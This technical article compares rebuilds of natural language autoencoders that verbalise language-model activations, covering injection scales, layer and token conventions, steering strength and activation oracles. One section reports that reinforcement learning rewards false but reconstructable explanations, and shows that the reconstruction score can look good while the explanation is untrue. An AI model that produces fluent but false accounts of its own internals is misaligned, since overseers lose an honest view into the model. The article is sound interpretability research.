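Some settings belong to the model server rather than the NLA. ToolHunter's example starts the server with its prefix cache switched off, but doesn't say why. A prefix cache reuses earlier computations for prompts that begin with the same tokens. Every verbalizer prompt has the same tokens and differs only in the vector behind the placeholder. A cache that compared only token IDs could therefore return a fluent, possibly accurate explanation of the previous activation instead of the current one.

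### The embedding factor in Gemma

ToolHunter also lists a problem specific to Gemma models, which multiply each token's embedding by √d, where d is the model's width. For Gemma-2-2B the factor is 48, because its width is 2,304, which is also the size of the activations in *srt-nla-av-gemma2-2b-v1*. The factor should apply to the ordinary words in the prompt but not to the injected activation, because the program has already set that activation's norm.

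In the released design, as ToolHunter describes it, the program looks up the prompt's embeddings, inserts the activation, and sends the finished sequence to the server. The result then depends on where the multiplication happens:

| Where the factor of 48 applies | Words in the prompt | Activation set to norm 150 |
|---|---|---|
| In the lookup only | Correct | 150 |
| In the model, to whatever it receives | Correct | 7,200 |
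| In both places | 48 times too long | 7,200 |
| Nowhere | 48 times too short | 150 |

*rlx-gemma 0.2.6*, an unofficial Rust port of Gemma, does the multiplication in the function that looks up tokens. An activation that replaces a row after this lookup keeps its norm, unless a later function scales the whole sequence again. Other libraries may do this differently.

Users can run an ordinary sentence, without any activation, to check whether a model multiplies the embeddings passed to it by √d. They run the sentence once as tokens and twice as embeddings from the raw table, with and without multiplying them by √d first. If the unscaled embeddings give the same predictions as the tokens, the model applies the factor itself, and the activation has to be divided by √d beforehand. If the scaled embeddings match, the activation can go in as it is.

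### Rebuilds with different scales

The rebuilds below all trained their own verbalizers. Those marked LoRA left the original model's weights fixed and trained small additional matrices, which takes far fewer computing resources.

| Model | Layers | Training of the verbalizer | Injection | Score on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All 28 | LoRA, supervised | Replace, norm 150 | Centred cosine 0.508 |
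| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | LoRA, supervised | Replace, norm 45.25 | FVE 0.353 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | LoRA | Replace, norm 1.01256 | "Content fidelity" 0.242 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | Supervised | Add, matched to the stream | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | LoRA, supervised and reinforcement | Matched to the stream | FVE about 0.78 |

α sets the ratio between the injected vector and what the early blocks add to it, and a verbalizer's weights adapt to that ratio during training. Different checkpoints can therefore use different scales without contradiction, but each needs the scale it was trained with, even if another value would have been better at the start. It also needs the same form of injection as in training, such as the additive formula of the Qwen3-8B verbalizer, and ceselder tells users never to hardcode the constants.

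*nla qwen2.5 7b universal av* uses the value 150 for all 28 layers of the model, with the layer's depth written into the prompt. The percentile rule would give a separate α for each layer, because norms grow with depth. A verbalizer can therefore learn to read vectors at a norm unrelated to their original size, though it may not read them as well as it could.

*Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18* gives no derivation for its scale of 1.01256, which goes against the appendix's advice to use a large α. The results are weak. In a question about the capital of the country containing Dallas, the verbalizer describes the word "the" as a technique for making beer, and "country" as Japan. But it also identifies Albert Einstein from the middle of his name and Mount Everest from the word "mountain", so some of the information in the activation reaches the verbalizer. The model is also the smallest of the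 five, so these examples can't show how much of the weakness comes from the scale.

Another way to avoid the problem is to inject the vector deeper in the network. *NLA / Activation-Verbalizer research checkpoints*, a set of experimental adapters for Gemma-4-E2B, includes runs that inject the activation at a deep layer without changing its native scale. A vector injected near the depth it came from skips the early layers, so there is less reason to enlarge it.

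The reconstructors differ too. anicka, in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-ar*, drops the learned map and uses the model's own activation as the reconstruction. The loss has an extra contrastive term, which rewards a reconstruction for being closer to its target activation than to others. This reconstructor has an average cosine of 0.932 on descriptions from the training set's source. The full path from activation to text and back scores 0.508, but that figure uses different text and is computed after subtracting each layer's mean activation. The subtraction matters because, if unit-norm activations have a mean of norm 0.9, always predicting the mean's direction gives an average cosine of 0.9.

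Rebuilds can also differ in how they number layers. AlexWortega takes the output of block 18 from entry 19 of the list of hidden states, because the list starts with the embeddings and the blocks are numbered from 0. On the Qwen2.5-1.5B page, the output of block 18 is entry 18, though its numbering may start from 1. A user who combined the code from one with the weights from the other would be one block off.

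The largest rebuild, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, is the most convincing. It reports the FVE on held-out text every ten steps, which rises from 53.0% to 65.7% after 10 steps, 72.6% after 100 and 77.5% after 590. The gain is 6.9 points between steps 10 and 100, then 6.4 points per tenfold increase in steps, close to the logarithmic growth that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. Matching the shape of a training curve is better evidence than ending near the same number, because a wrong convention is less likely to reproduce the whole curve.

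Even so, nobody could recalculate most of that curve from the released files, because ceselder saved the verbalizer every 100 steps but the reconstructor only at the end. Both change during training, so scoring the step-100 verbalizer with the final reconstructor gives the FVE of a pair that never existed during training.

All of these scores are self-reported, and most of the projects are informal. AlexWortega describes the code as "vibe-coded" over about two days, and anicka calls the project a DIY replication. ceselder labels most of the Qwen3.6-27B page as text by Claude that may be useful, and gives the batch size as 522 above that label and 504 below it. The projects show which choices people had to make, but they are less useful for deciding which choice is best, because no two differ only in α.

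### Two scores for the Qwen2.5-7B pair

kitft gives the official Qwen2.5-7B pair an FVE of 0.752, while AlexWortega quotes about 0.375. The choice of baseline can't explain the difference, as calculated earlier. AlexWortega concludes from the lower figure that the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B rebuild, at 0.353, is "within a hair" of the official pair. If 0.752 is the right comparison, the rebuild explains less than half as much variance as the official pair.

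AlexWortega's label for the lower figure, "FVE_meannorm", doesn't explain why it is lower. The label seems to refer to a baseline that rescales the mean to unit norm, which would raise the score. Names here are also an unreliable guide to formulas. The score called "fve_nrm_cen" in *srt-nla-av-gemma2-2b-v1* is ½(1 + cos), computed after subtracting the mean from both vectors. On that scale an unrelated reconstruction with a cosine of 0 scores 0.5, where an ordinary FVE would be at or below 0. If 0.752 were a score of this kind, the centred cosine would be 0.504. Nothing on kitft's page suggests that it is, and ToolHunter describes the official error as the usual 2(1 − cos).

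Differences in the data could explain more of the gap. kitft measured 0.752 on the training set, half of it chat conversations from WildChat and half web text from Ultra-FineWeb. Overfitting might have inflated that figure, but it probably doesn't account for half of it, since ceselder's 78% comes from held-out text. A narrow test set could lower the FVE to 0.375 even if the reconstructions were just as good. At a baseline of 0.72, the value calculated earlier for another Qwen2.5-7B reconstructor, an FVE of 0.752 corresponds to an error of 0.18. For the same error to give 0.375, the baseline would have to be 0.29, and the activations would have to be so alike that their mean has a norm of 0.85. Texts on one subject, or activations from one kind of token, might be that similar. AlexWortega's test set doesn't seem so narrow, because its baseline for Qwen3-1.7B is 0.78.

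The remaining possible cause is how the pair was measured. FVE can depend heavily on which text the reconstructor reads. One of AlexWortega's early versions had an FVE of 0.363 on summaries from the teacher model and 0.053 on its own verbalizer's text. The lower figure, 0.375, falls within the range of 0.3 to 0.4 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give for a warm start, so it may be a score from before reinforcement learning that was reported as the final one. Running the released verbalizer at the wrong injection scale, or on activations from the wrong block, could also have lowered the score.

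A misquotation seems the simplest explanation, because AlexWortega gives no source for 0.375 and wrongly credits the NLA paper to "Lin et al." Separately, researchers who used the released code to train a new Qwen2.5-7B pair on a fifth of the documents reached 0.70. Their result makes 0.752 a plausible score for the official code, but it doesn't test the released weights. Someone could settle the matter by running the released pair on a few thousand fresh activations and publishing the mean cosine and both baselines along with the FVE.

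Official figures don't always match exactly either. A copy of the Gemma-3-27B page, *nla gemma3 27b L41 av*, lists an FVE of 0.763 on the training set, while the paper reports 0.71. Longer training or different test data could easily explain the difference.

The comparison with Qwen3-1.7B has a further problem. As ceselder's page points out, each base model has its own baseline, so equal FVEs on two models don't mean equal errors. The rewards and FVEs on that page imply a baseline of about 0.45 for Qwen3.6-27B, assuming the errors are for unit-norm vectors. An error of 0.3 would then give an FVE of 0.33 on that model and 0.62 on Qwen3-1.7B.

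### High FVE from false explanations

Reaching the published FVE on the right model and data is only limited evidence that a rebuild matched every important convention. The group that trained the new Qwen2.5-7B pair weakened this inference with an experiment that kept the training method the same and changed only Claude's summaries in the warm start.

First they added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence used up part of the 150-token limit and carried no information about the activation.

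Then they asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. For example, in the summary of an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge each claim against its text, with partial credit for partly true claims. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, and the table follows their usage.

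| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries nearly caught up with the ordinary NLA in FVE, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful while improving its reconstructions. In both cases the reward favoured text that the reconstructor could use, whether or not it was true.

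The last word of the snippet is probably part of the explanation. Claude nearly always quoted it correctly, even when told to say only false things. The researchers trained another NLA on just the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps. So a correct quotation may account for most of the score, regardless of what the other paragraphs contain. The false statements may also vary predictably with the subject. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about libraries, a reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which activations.

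The model and its training set were small, and a language model did the judging, so the exact percentages may not hold for other NLAs. But two other observations support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. AlexWortega found that rewarding reconstruction alone made the verbalizer write in a fixed template, with phrases such as "Immediate semantic expectations", while the FVE rose from 0.353 to 0.40.

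AlexWortega's explanation is that the reconstructor memorises the template. This explanation is incomplete, because text that is the same for every activation can't beat a constant prediction, so its FVE would be at most 0. Some words must still have varied with the activation. AlexWortega also proposes testing for collapse by comparing the FVE on the teacher's summaries with the FVE on the verbalizer's own text, where a gap near zero is a bad sign. This may work for lightly trained models, but successful reinforcement learning should also close the gap, since it trains the reconstructor on the verbalizer's text.

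FVE mainly tests whether the parts of a rebuild are compatible. If the verbalizer needs vectors of norm 150 but receives them at norm 1, or the reconstructor comes from a different run, the score should drop. FVE is much less sensitive to a mistake made consistently throughout. A team that took every activation from the block after the intended one, in both training and testing, could still get an excellent FVE.

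Rewriting the explanations doesn't show whether they are true either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording. But a false statement about Portuguese fishing villages helps the reconstructor just as much in French. Testing for truth requires comparing the explanations with texts whose content is known. On that measure, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better than the small Qwen2.5-7B pair, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64% were judged true.

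## Which layer and which token: how the choice of activation changes results

Two of the NLA rebuilds use different vectors for "layer 18", and a high FVE wouldn't show which one matches the original. "Last token" is just as ambiguous. Researchers make both choices before any scaling or training, so a mistake in either affects every later step.

### "Layer 18, last token" in code

AlexWortega gets this activation by running a text through Qwen3-1.7B and taking `hidden_states[19][0, -1]`. The 19 selects an entry in a list of residual stream vectors, the 0 selects the first text in the batch, and the −1 selects the last token.

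The model has 28 blocks, numbered from 0 to 27. According to *Model outputs*, in Hugging Face's documentation for the library that AlexWortega uses, the embeddings come first in the list of hidden states, so the output of block 18 is entry 19. Entry 18 is the output of block 17, which is also the input to block 18. Someone who counts blocks from 1 would be right to call entry 18 "layer 18".

TransformerLens has names for both ends of a block, `hook_in` and `hook_out`, and `hook_in` replaces the older name `hook_resid_pre`. Users can also stop the model partway and take the vector it has reached. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains that the stopping layer is exclusive, so stopping at layer 1 runs only the first block. The number 18 therefore gives different vectors in different commands:

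| Command | Vector |
|---|---|
| `hidden_states[18]` | Input of block 18 |
| `hidden_states[19]` | Output of block 18 |
| `blocks.18.hook_in` | Input of block 18 |
| `blocks.18.hook_out` | Output of block 18 |
| `stop_at_layer=18` | Input of block 18 |

All five commands return a vector of the same width. The input and output of a block are also similar, because the block only adds to the residual stream. If the stream has norm 100 and the block adds a vector of norm 20 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.98.

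The experiment that applied a layer-20 verbalizer to every layer of Qwen2.5-7B suggests that an error of one block may have little effect. On 2,000 texts, the mean cosine between original and reconstruction stayed above 0.50 from layer 10 to layer 25. In a test with 500 activations from the same layer, the correct one was among the ten nearest to the reconstruction more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The scores peaked at layer 20, but a user who was one layer off would probably see slightly worse explanations and no obvious failure.

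Larger mistakes are easier to catch. An answer in the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2* explains that a Llama 2 user who expected activations from a convenience function got the scores for the next token instead. Llama 2's activations have 4,096 entries, while the scores have 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary, so printing the output's width reveals the error.

### The last entry may already be normalised

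Models normalise the stream once more after the last block, before they compute the scores. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user who had counted 13 entries for GPT-2's 12 blocks asked whether the thirteenth came before or after this step. Hugging Face gives no general rule, but warns in its documentation that the last entry doesn't always match the separate output `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process that output before returning it.

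A quick test is to compare the last entry in the list of hidden states with the model's final hidden state. The user who posted *Swin transformer hidden states( feature map) different* did this for an image model and found that they differed. If they match, both could be normalised or both could be raw. To find out which, the researcher has to record the last block's output directly and compare it with the last entry.

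The distinction matters most in comparisons across layers. In the layer-20 verbalizer experiment, the last layer, 27, looked unlike all the others, and its reconstructions were no better than those made from another text's explanation. The experimenter concluded that this layer lies in a categorically different part of the representation space. That may be true, since the last block prepares the model's output. But if the activations came from the last entry of Hugging Face's list of hidden states, the final normalisation could account for some of the difference, because its learned scale multiplies each coordinate separately and so changes a vector's direction as well as its length.

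The final normalisation can also cause problems when someone shortens a model. AlexWortega's reconstructor keeps the first 19 blocks of Qwen3-1.7B and replaces this normalisation with a step that does nothing. Otherwise, the normalisation would apply a scale learned for the output of block 27 to the output of block 18. Training could correct for this, but the reconstructor would start from a worse position.

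### TransformerLens and altered weights

Two libraries can return different vectors for the same model, even with the right block and token. For years, TransformerLens changed a model's weights as it loaded them. These changes make the model easier to analyse without affecting its predictions, but they alter some activations.

The change that affects the residual stream works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries. Since every block starts with this subtraction, the mean never affects the model's output, and the library can remove it from all the weights that write to the stream. For example, if the stream at some token is (5, 1, 3, 3), centring changes it to (2, −2, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns both into the same vector, but the first has norm 6.6 and the second 2.8, and their cosine similarity is only 0.43. In a real model the difference is small if the mean is close to zero.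 RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring these weights in a model that uses it would change the predictions.

The older loader made four changes by default:

| Change to the weights | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean from weights that write to the stream | Residual stream | Predictions |
| Move LayerNorm's scale and shift into the next matrix | Vector between LayerNorm and that matrix | Residual stream |
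| Subtract the mean from the final matrix | Scores for the next token | Probabilities |
| Move the attention heads' value biases into one shared bias | Output of each head | Output of the attention block |

In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own version of each model and by default leaves the weights unchanged. Users have to switch on a compatibility mode to get the old behaviour. Scripts written for the old and new loaders can therefore record different activations from GPT-2 at the same named point.

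The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names work by default in the new loader, which affects whether a user would notice the difference in weights. The migration guide says that `hook_resid_pre` still works. If so, an old script would run and return vectors from unaltered weights without warning. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that the old names work only after the user switches that mode on, which means the script should stop with an error. Users can also switch on the old names without the changes to the weights, so a working name doesn't show which weights are in use.

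TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for studying the norm of the residual stream and advises against it for matching Hugging Face's scores. Both recommendations are reasonable, but norms from one project may not be comparable with another's as a result. An injection scale based on a percentile of those norms could also be wrong. The mode changes the weights in place, and the only way to undo it is to reload the model.

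The same hook name can also refer to different points in different models. In compatibility mode, `hook_attn_in` usually returns the residual stream before the normalisation that precedes attention. In OLMo 2, which places its normalisation elsewhere in the block, the same hook returns the residual stream after attention.

In some models, even a mathematically neutral change affects the output. A mixture-of-experts model has several MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the errors in Mixtral's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision, and recommends leaving the weights of such models unprocessed.

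### The first token

Many tokenizers put a special start marker before the text. TransformerLens's older loader adds one by default, even for models that never saw it in training, because attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing else to attend to, and lose information about the token there. The loader adds the marker only when the input is a string, so if the user passes token IDs instead, the text's first token takes the first position. In ROME, the same difference in position determined whether an edit ruined the model.

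In *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, a user took the activation at position 0 of Llama 2 and got the same vector for every sentence. Another user had run into the same problem and traced it to the start marker. The practice of using the first token's activation to represent a text comes from BERT, an older type of model in which every token can attend to every other. In Llama 2, the first token can't attend to later ones, so the start marker's activation is the same for every text.

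This error is easy to find when it produces identical vectors, but harder to notice when the start marker is one of many tokens in an average. The start marker's activation can have a much larger norm than the others, so Anders left that token out when he tested Bloom's SAEs.

Suppose the start marker's activation has norm 3,000, and a researcher builds a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of neutral texts from that of happy texts. If all the texts have 20 tokens, the start marker contributes a vector of norm 150 to each average, and the subtraction removes it. But if the neutral texts have 25 tokens, the marker contributes only 120 to their average, and a vector of norm 30 remains. If the real difference between happy and neutral texts has norm 10 and is at right angles to this remainder, the steering vector mostly reflects the difference in text length. Its cosine is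 0.95 with the start marker's direction and 0.32 with the difference the researcher wanted.

Leaving out the first position solves this problem, but not every problem with early tokens. A word near the start of a text has little context, so its activation may contain less of what the researcher is looking for.

### Padding and the index −1

Padding can change which token an index selects when a program processes texts of different lengths together. If a batch has one text of three tokens and one of five, the program adds two filler tokens to the shorter text. If it adds them on the right, index −1 selects a filler token in that text instead of the last real token. Padding on the left avoids this, but index 0 then selects a filler token in the shorter text.

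A filler token placed after the text can attend to it, so the filler token's activation may still contain information about the text. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could therefore do better than chance on these activations. A researcher who sees the modest score might conclude that the model represents the concept weakly.

AlexWortega's extraction code avoids padding errors because it processes one text at a time. If someone batched the texts to save time and padded them on the right, index −1 would give the wrong activation for every text except the longest in each batch. The correct index would be the number of real tokens minus one. With left padding, −1 would still work. Averages should also exclude padding, since otherwise 90% of the positions averaged for a 10-token text padded to 100 would be filler.

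With left padding, the model needs an attention mask that excludes the padding tokens, because otherwise every real token attends to them. TransformerLens normally creates this mask itself, but not when the user starts the computation from a middle layer. In GPT-2, the program also has to number positions from the first real token, or every real token gets the wrong position vector.

To check for these problems, a researcher can run a short text alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. The short text's activations should be the same in both runs, apart from rounding.

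### Chat templates

Chat models take each message in a template, with markers that show who is speaking and where the message ends. To get an answer, the program usually adds a generation prompt, a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. If a message ends in the word "colour", "the last token" could mean "colour", the marker that closes the user's turn, or the last token of the generation prompt. The model has processed the whole message at all three positions, but it is about to write the first word of its answer only at the end of the generation prompt.

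AlexWortega's short example uses three formats. The text under study has no template, the verbalizer's prompt has the chat template and a generation prompt, and the reconstructor's prompt has no template and no special tokens added by the tokenizer. Each format has to match what that model received in training, so making them consistent would break at least one part.

The model can also receive two start markers if the template includes one and the user passes the finished text as a string to a library that adds its own. Every later token then shifts by one position, so a position that the researcher worked out from the original text points to the wrong token. Printing the tokens next to their positions would show the duplicate and the shift.

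### The last token or an average

An activation at the last token can draw on the whole text, but much of it may concern that token and what should follow. AlexWortega's examples show this. For "The capital of France is Paris.", where the last token is probably the full stop, the first sentence of the explanation is about a list with an incomplete item, and France doesn't come up. For a political sentence that breaks off at "because", the explanations from two later versions of the verbalizer both begin with the word "because" and what might follow it. A user who wants to know what the model represents about the subject would do better to take an earlier token, or several.

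An average over tokens keeps what the positions have in common, such as the topic or mood, while details that vary from word to word partly cancel. It also doesn't show where in the text something appeared. If the model computes an answer at token 80 of 100, an average over all 100 tokens mixes the answer with the 79 activations before it. ROME also averages keys, but over random prefixes and always at the subject's last token.

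### Answers in NLA explanations, token by token

An experiment with the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA varied the token position while keeping the model, layer and verbalizer the same. The researcher gave the model problems from a version of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and checked how often the final answer appeared in the explanation. The rate was clearly too low at first, when the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had done any of the calculation. When the researcher used tokens from the model's own solution instead, the answer appeared more often the closer the token was to the final answer.

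Someone who had stopped after the first attempt might have wrongly reported that NLAs can't reveal a model's answer. But a high rate at the answer token is only weak evidence that the NLA reveals anything hidden, because the answer is the word being read at that position and NLA explanations tend to quote the last word.

The separator just before the final answer in GSM8K solutions is the more informative position, because the model hasn't yet written its final answer. But the number may already have appeared in the last line of the calculation, so a stricter test would use the token just before the number first appears.

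The position also changed how much the answer helped the reconstructor. The researcher deleted the answer from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. At the separator, they worsened more when the model had solved the problem correctly than when it hadn't. At the answer token, they worsened about as much in both cases. Whether correctness appears to matter therefore depends on which position a study uses.

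Reconstruction errors were about 30% higher for activations from wrong solutions, so a test set with harder problems could lower an NLA's score even if every convention was right. The researcher also saw garbled or repetitive explanations for some wrong solutions but for no correct ones. The experiment used one small model, and larger NLAs may behave differently.

### Rebuilding emotion vectors without the code

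People who rebuild an NLA can look up the layer and prompts in the released files. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, had to work from a paper's description instead. In that paper, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions in its residual stream for emotions such as happiness and fear, and that steering with them changes what the model prefers. Anthropic had released neither the code nor the model's weights, so Hong rebuilt the method for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

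Hong had the model write 205,200 stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. The emotion vectors are averages of activations from layer 21 of 32, about two thirds of the way through the model, with directions unrelated to emotion removed. The averages start at token 50 of each story, which avoids the start marker and allows time for a mood to develop.

Hong followed the paper "where specified", but the post doesn't list the choices the paper left open. It also doesn't say whether layer 21 means the block's input or output, whether the stories were inside a chat template when Hong recorded the activations, or how many directions the cleaning step removed. A third team would have to guess these details.

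Hong tested the vectors on twelve short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a child's first steps, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The table compares the full run with an earlier, smaller one that used 50 stories per emotion.

| Test | Smaller run | Full run | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion's own name among the 20 tokens its vector favours most | 3 of 30 | 57 of 171 | 20 |
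| Implied emotion ranked first | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8 |
| Mean rank of the implied emotion | 3.17 | 1.33 | 3.0 or lower |
| Steering changes preferences in the expected direction | 10 of 10 | 3 of 35 | 25 |

In the full run, nine scenarios had a rank of 1 and the mean rank was 1.33, so the other three had ranks of 2, 2 and 3. This is a good result for vectors that Hong averaged over long stories and compared with single tokens in a different kind of text. It suggests that the undocumented choices don't matter much for detecting an emotion, at least in this model. Hong says the rebuild met nine of eleven criteria, but the post's table shows ten passes, with only the direction of steering failing.

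One convention in the reading tests seems to be wrong. Hong reports cosines between about −1.5 and 2.0 and attributes the wide range to the larger norm of Llama's activations. But a cosine must lie between −1 and 1, and it doesn't depend on the norm. The code probably divides the dot product by the norm of the emotion vector but not by the norm of the activation. This doesn't change the ranking for any of the twelve scenarios, because dividing by the activation's norm would scale all the scores for one scenario equally. It could affect results that compare different texts, such as the finding that 139 of the 171 emotions correlate with the model's preferences, because the texts' activations may have different norms.

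The steering result is harder to explain. In Anthropic's experiment, emotions that went with a preference for an activity also increased that preference when the researchers added them, with a correlation of 0.85. Hong got −0.962, a stronger correlation with the opposite sign. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average preference falls. But the smaller run used the same model and got the right sign for all ten emotions, so Llama's safety training can't be the whole explanation unless those ten emotions were unusual.

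A reversed sign in the code would also produce this pattern. It would have to be in the steering step or in the calculation of the new preferences, because a reversed sign in the emotion vectors would have made the reading tests fail too.

The effects are also very small. Steering Llama towards "content" lowered the average preference score by 4.6 points, whereas Anthropic's steering of Claude towards "blissful" raised it by 212. For "hostile", the changes were +0.7 for Llama and −303 for Claude. Hong points out that Llama's scores cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effects are about 46 and 430 times smaller. The steering was supposed to change only the tokens that describe each activity, and their positions shift when a template or start marker adds tokens in front. Printing the tokens that the code changed would show whether they were the right ones.

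## Experiments that vary injection strength, ablation method or scoring

Hong's steering had almost no effect on Llama, but another strength might have worked. Testing this requires repeating the experiment at several strengths while keeping everything else fixed. The same applies to other choices, such as what replaces an ablated component or which examples go into a score.

### Steering strength relative to the norm

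The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length has less influence in later layers. One remedy is to scale the vector in proportion to the average norm at each layer.

A researcher tested this on instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The strength at each layer was the residual stream's average norm over a few prompts, divided by the square root of the model's width and multiplied by a common factor. At a width of 4,096 and a factor of 1, the vector added at each layer has 1.6% of the stream's norm. The researcher steered every layer between 40% and 90% of the depth, which in a 32-layer model means about 16 additions in the same direction. If the stream's norm stayed constant across layers, these would add up to 25% of it, or 75% at a factor of 3.

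Steering towards refusal made all four models safer on two sets of harmful requests. At a factor of 1, Qwen's safety score rose from 89.6% to 97.3% and Gemma's from 98.9% to 100%. At a factor of 3, all four models collapsed. The researcher concludes that the formula puts the limit at the same relative strength in every model. That is plausible, but the write-up describes no comparison with a fixed strength. The collapse at 3 also doesn't show that the limits are the same, because a model that fails at 1.5 and one that fails at 2.9 would both have collapsed by 3.

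The researcher also compared steering at every token with steering at the last token only. Steering every token changed behaviour more in both directions, while steering the last token gave smaller changes but stayed stable over a wider range of strengths. A strength chosen for one therefore doesn't carry over to the other. In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, methods that left a token alone when it already had the desired trait restored the trait as well as steering every token did, and preserved the models' other abilities better.

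### The same vector in chat and in agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing single chat questions, but many models now work as agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls over several turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether a given strength has the same effect in both settings. Pinto's earlier work had described the difference with one ratio per model, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at a single strength.

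Such a ratio depends on the strength because steering effects usually follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a vector at strength s has the effect 1/(1 + (m/s)⁴), where m is the strength that gives half the full effect. If m is 10 in chat and 7 in the agent, the effect at strength 5 is 6% in chat and 21% in the agent, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio falls to 1.6 at strength 10 and 1.05 at strength 20.

Pinto therefore measured the whole curve in both settings, using the same direction and instruction. One set of vectors made the models refuse requests, and another removed refusals. Random directions of the same norm served as controls. The table covers the six cases that passed Pinto's checks. Gemma has no ratio because Pinto added the model after that part of the analysis.

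| Model and aim | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Agent as % of chat | Lowest and highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, add refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | 0.07–1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, remove refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% | 0.59–3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, remove refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% | 0.87–2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, add refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 0.84–10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, add refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 0.91–2.01 |
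| Gemma-3-12B, add refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | – |

In all five cases with a ratio, steering was stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others. The ratio is 1.00 for Llama at strength 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B steered to refuse at strength 53. Someone who measured only at those strengths would conclude that steering works the same in an agent, although Llama needs more strength there and Qwen much less. A shift along the strength axis can't fully explain this, because the ratio in the example above approaches 1 but never crosses it. In Pinto's own test, the shape of the curve also changes in three of the five cases.

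Fitting a curve can give a misleading half-effect strength. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to refuse, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to −0.005 at strength 43, after its output had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the half-effect strength at 37.1, which was 20.4 higher than in chat and past the point where the output became incoherent. The measured response crossed one half at a strength 3.6 lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case.

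For the accepted cases, Pinto repeated the analysis with 56 combinations of settings. The direction of the shift agreed in at least 93% of them, but its size varied by up to a factor of three between curve shapes. Llama's shift, the only increase, was no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter limit on the strengths included. Pinto designed an experiment to test whether changing the agent's prompt causes the shift, but didn't run it.

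### Injection strength in activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues scale an injected activation to match the norm of the stream it joins, but they could just as well have made it twice or half as long. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests larger scales along with several other changes. The team trained each oracle on 50 million tokens and scored it on AObench, a new benchmark on which a score of 0 means chance.

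| Change to the oracle for Qwen3-8B | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New question-and-answer data | 0.066 |
| The model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of 18 | 0.025 |
| Activations from five layers instead of one | 0.05 |
| Twice the injection strength | 0.023 |

Together the changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435, and the team calls the gains in capability marginal. The evidence is weakest for the change in injection strength. According to FriendliAI's *qwen3 8b ao v3 best steering2p0*, a hosted copy of the oracle's description, the gain of 0.023 comes from comparing one training run at double strength with the average of four runs at the original strength. More runs were under way when the team lost access to the machine. Ordinary variation between runs could easily produce a difference of this size.

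The team still recommends choosing the strength carefully, because the hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 79% to 85%. This score averages four tests, only one of which directly measures whether the oracle invented details. The other three measure whether it can identify the subject of a problem, notice missing information and predict a hidden number.

The same team reports that every run with NLA-style injection did significantly worse on Qwen3-8B, though it made no formal comparison. The two styles differ in the formula, the norm and the layer, and any of these could be responsible. Karvonen and colleagues had tested the layer alone, and moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 1 improved the result by 11% on a test where models follow secret encoded instructions.

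The choice of score can matter more than any of these changes. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But it favoured "No" less strongly when the right answer was "Yes". AUC captures this difference by measuring how often a randomly chosen "Yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "No" case. The oracle's AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A team that rebuilt this oracle and reported only accuracy would think the oracle had failed.

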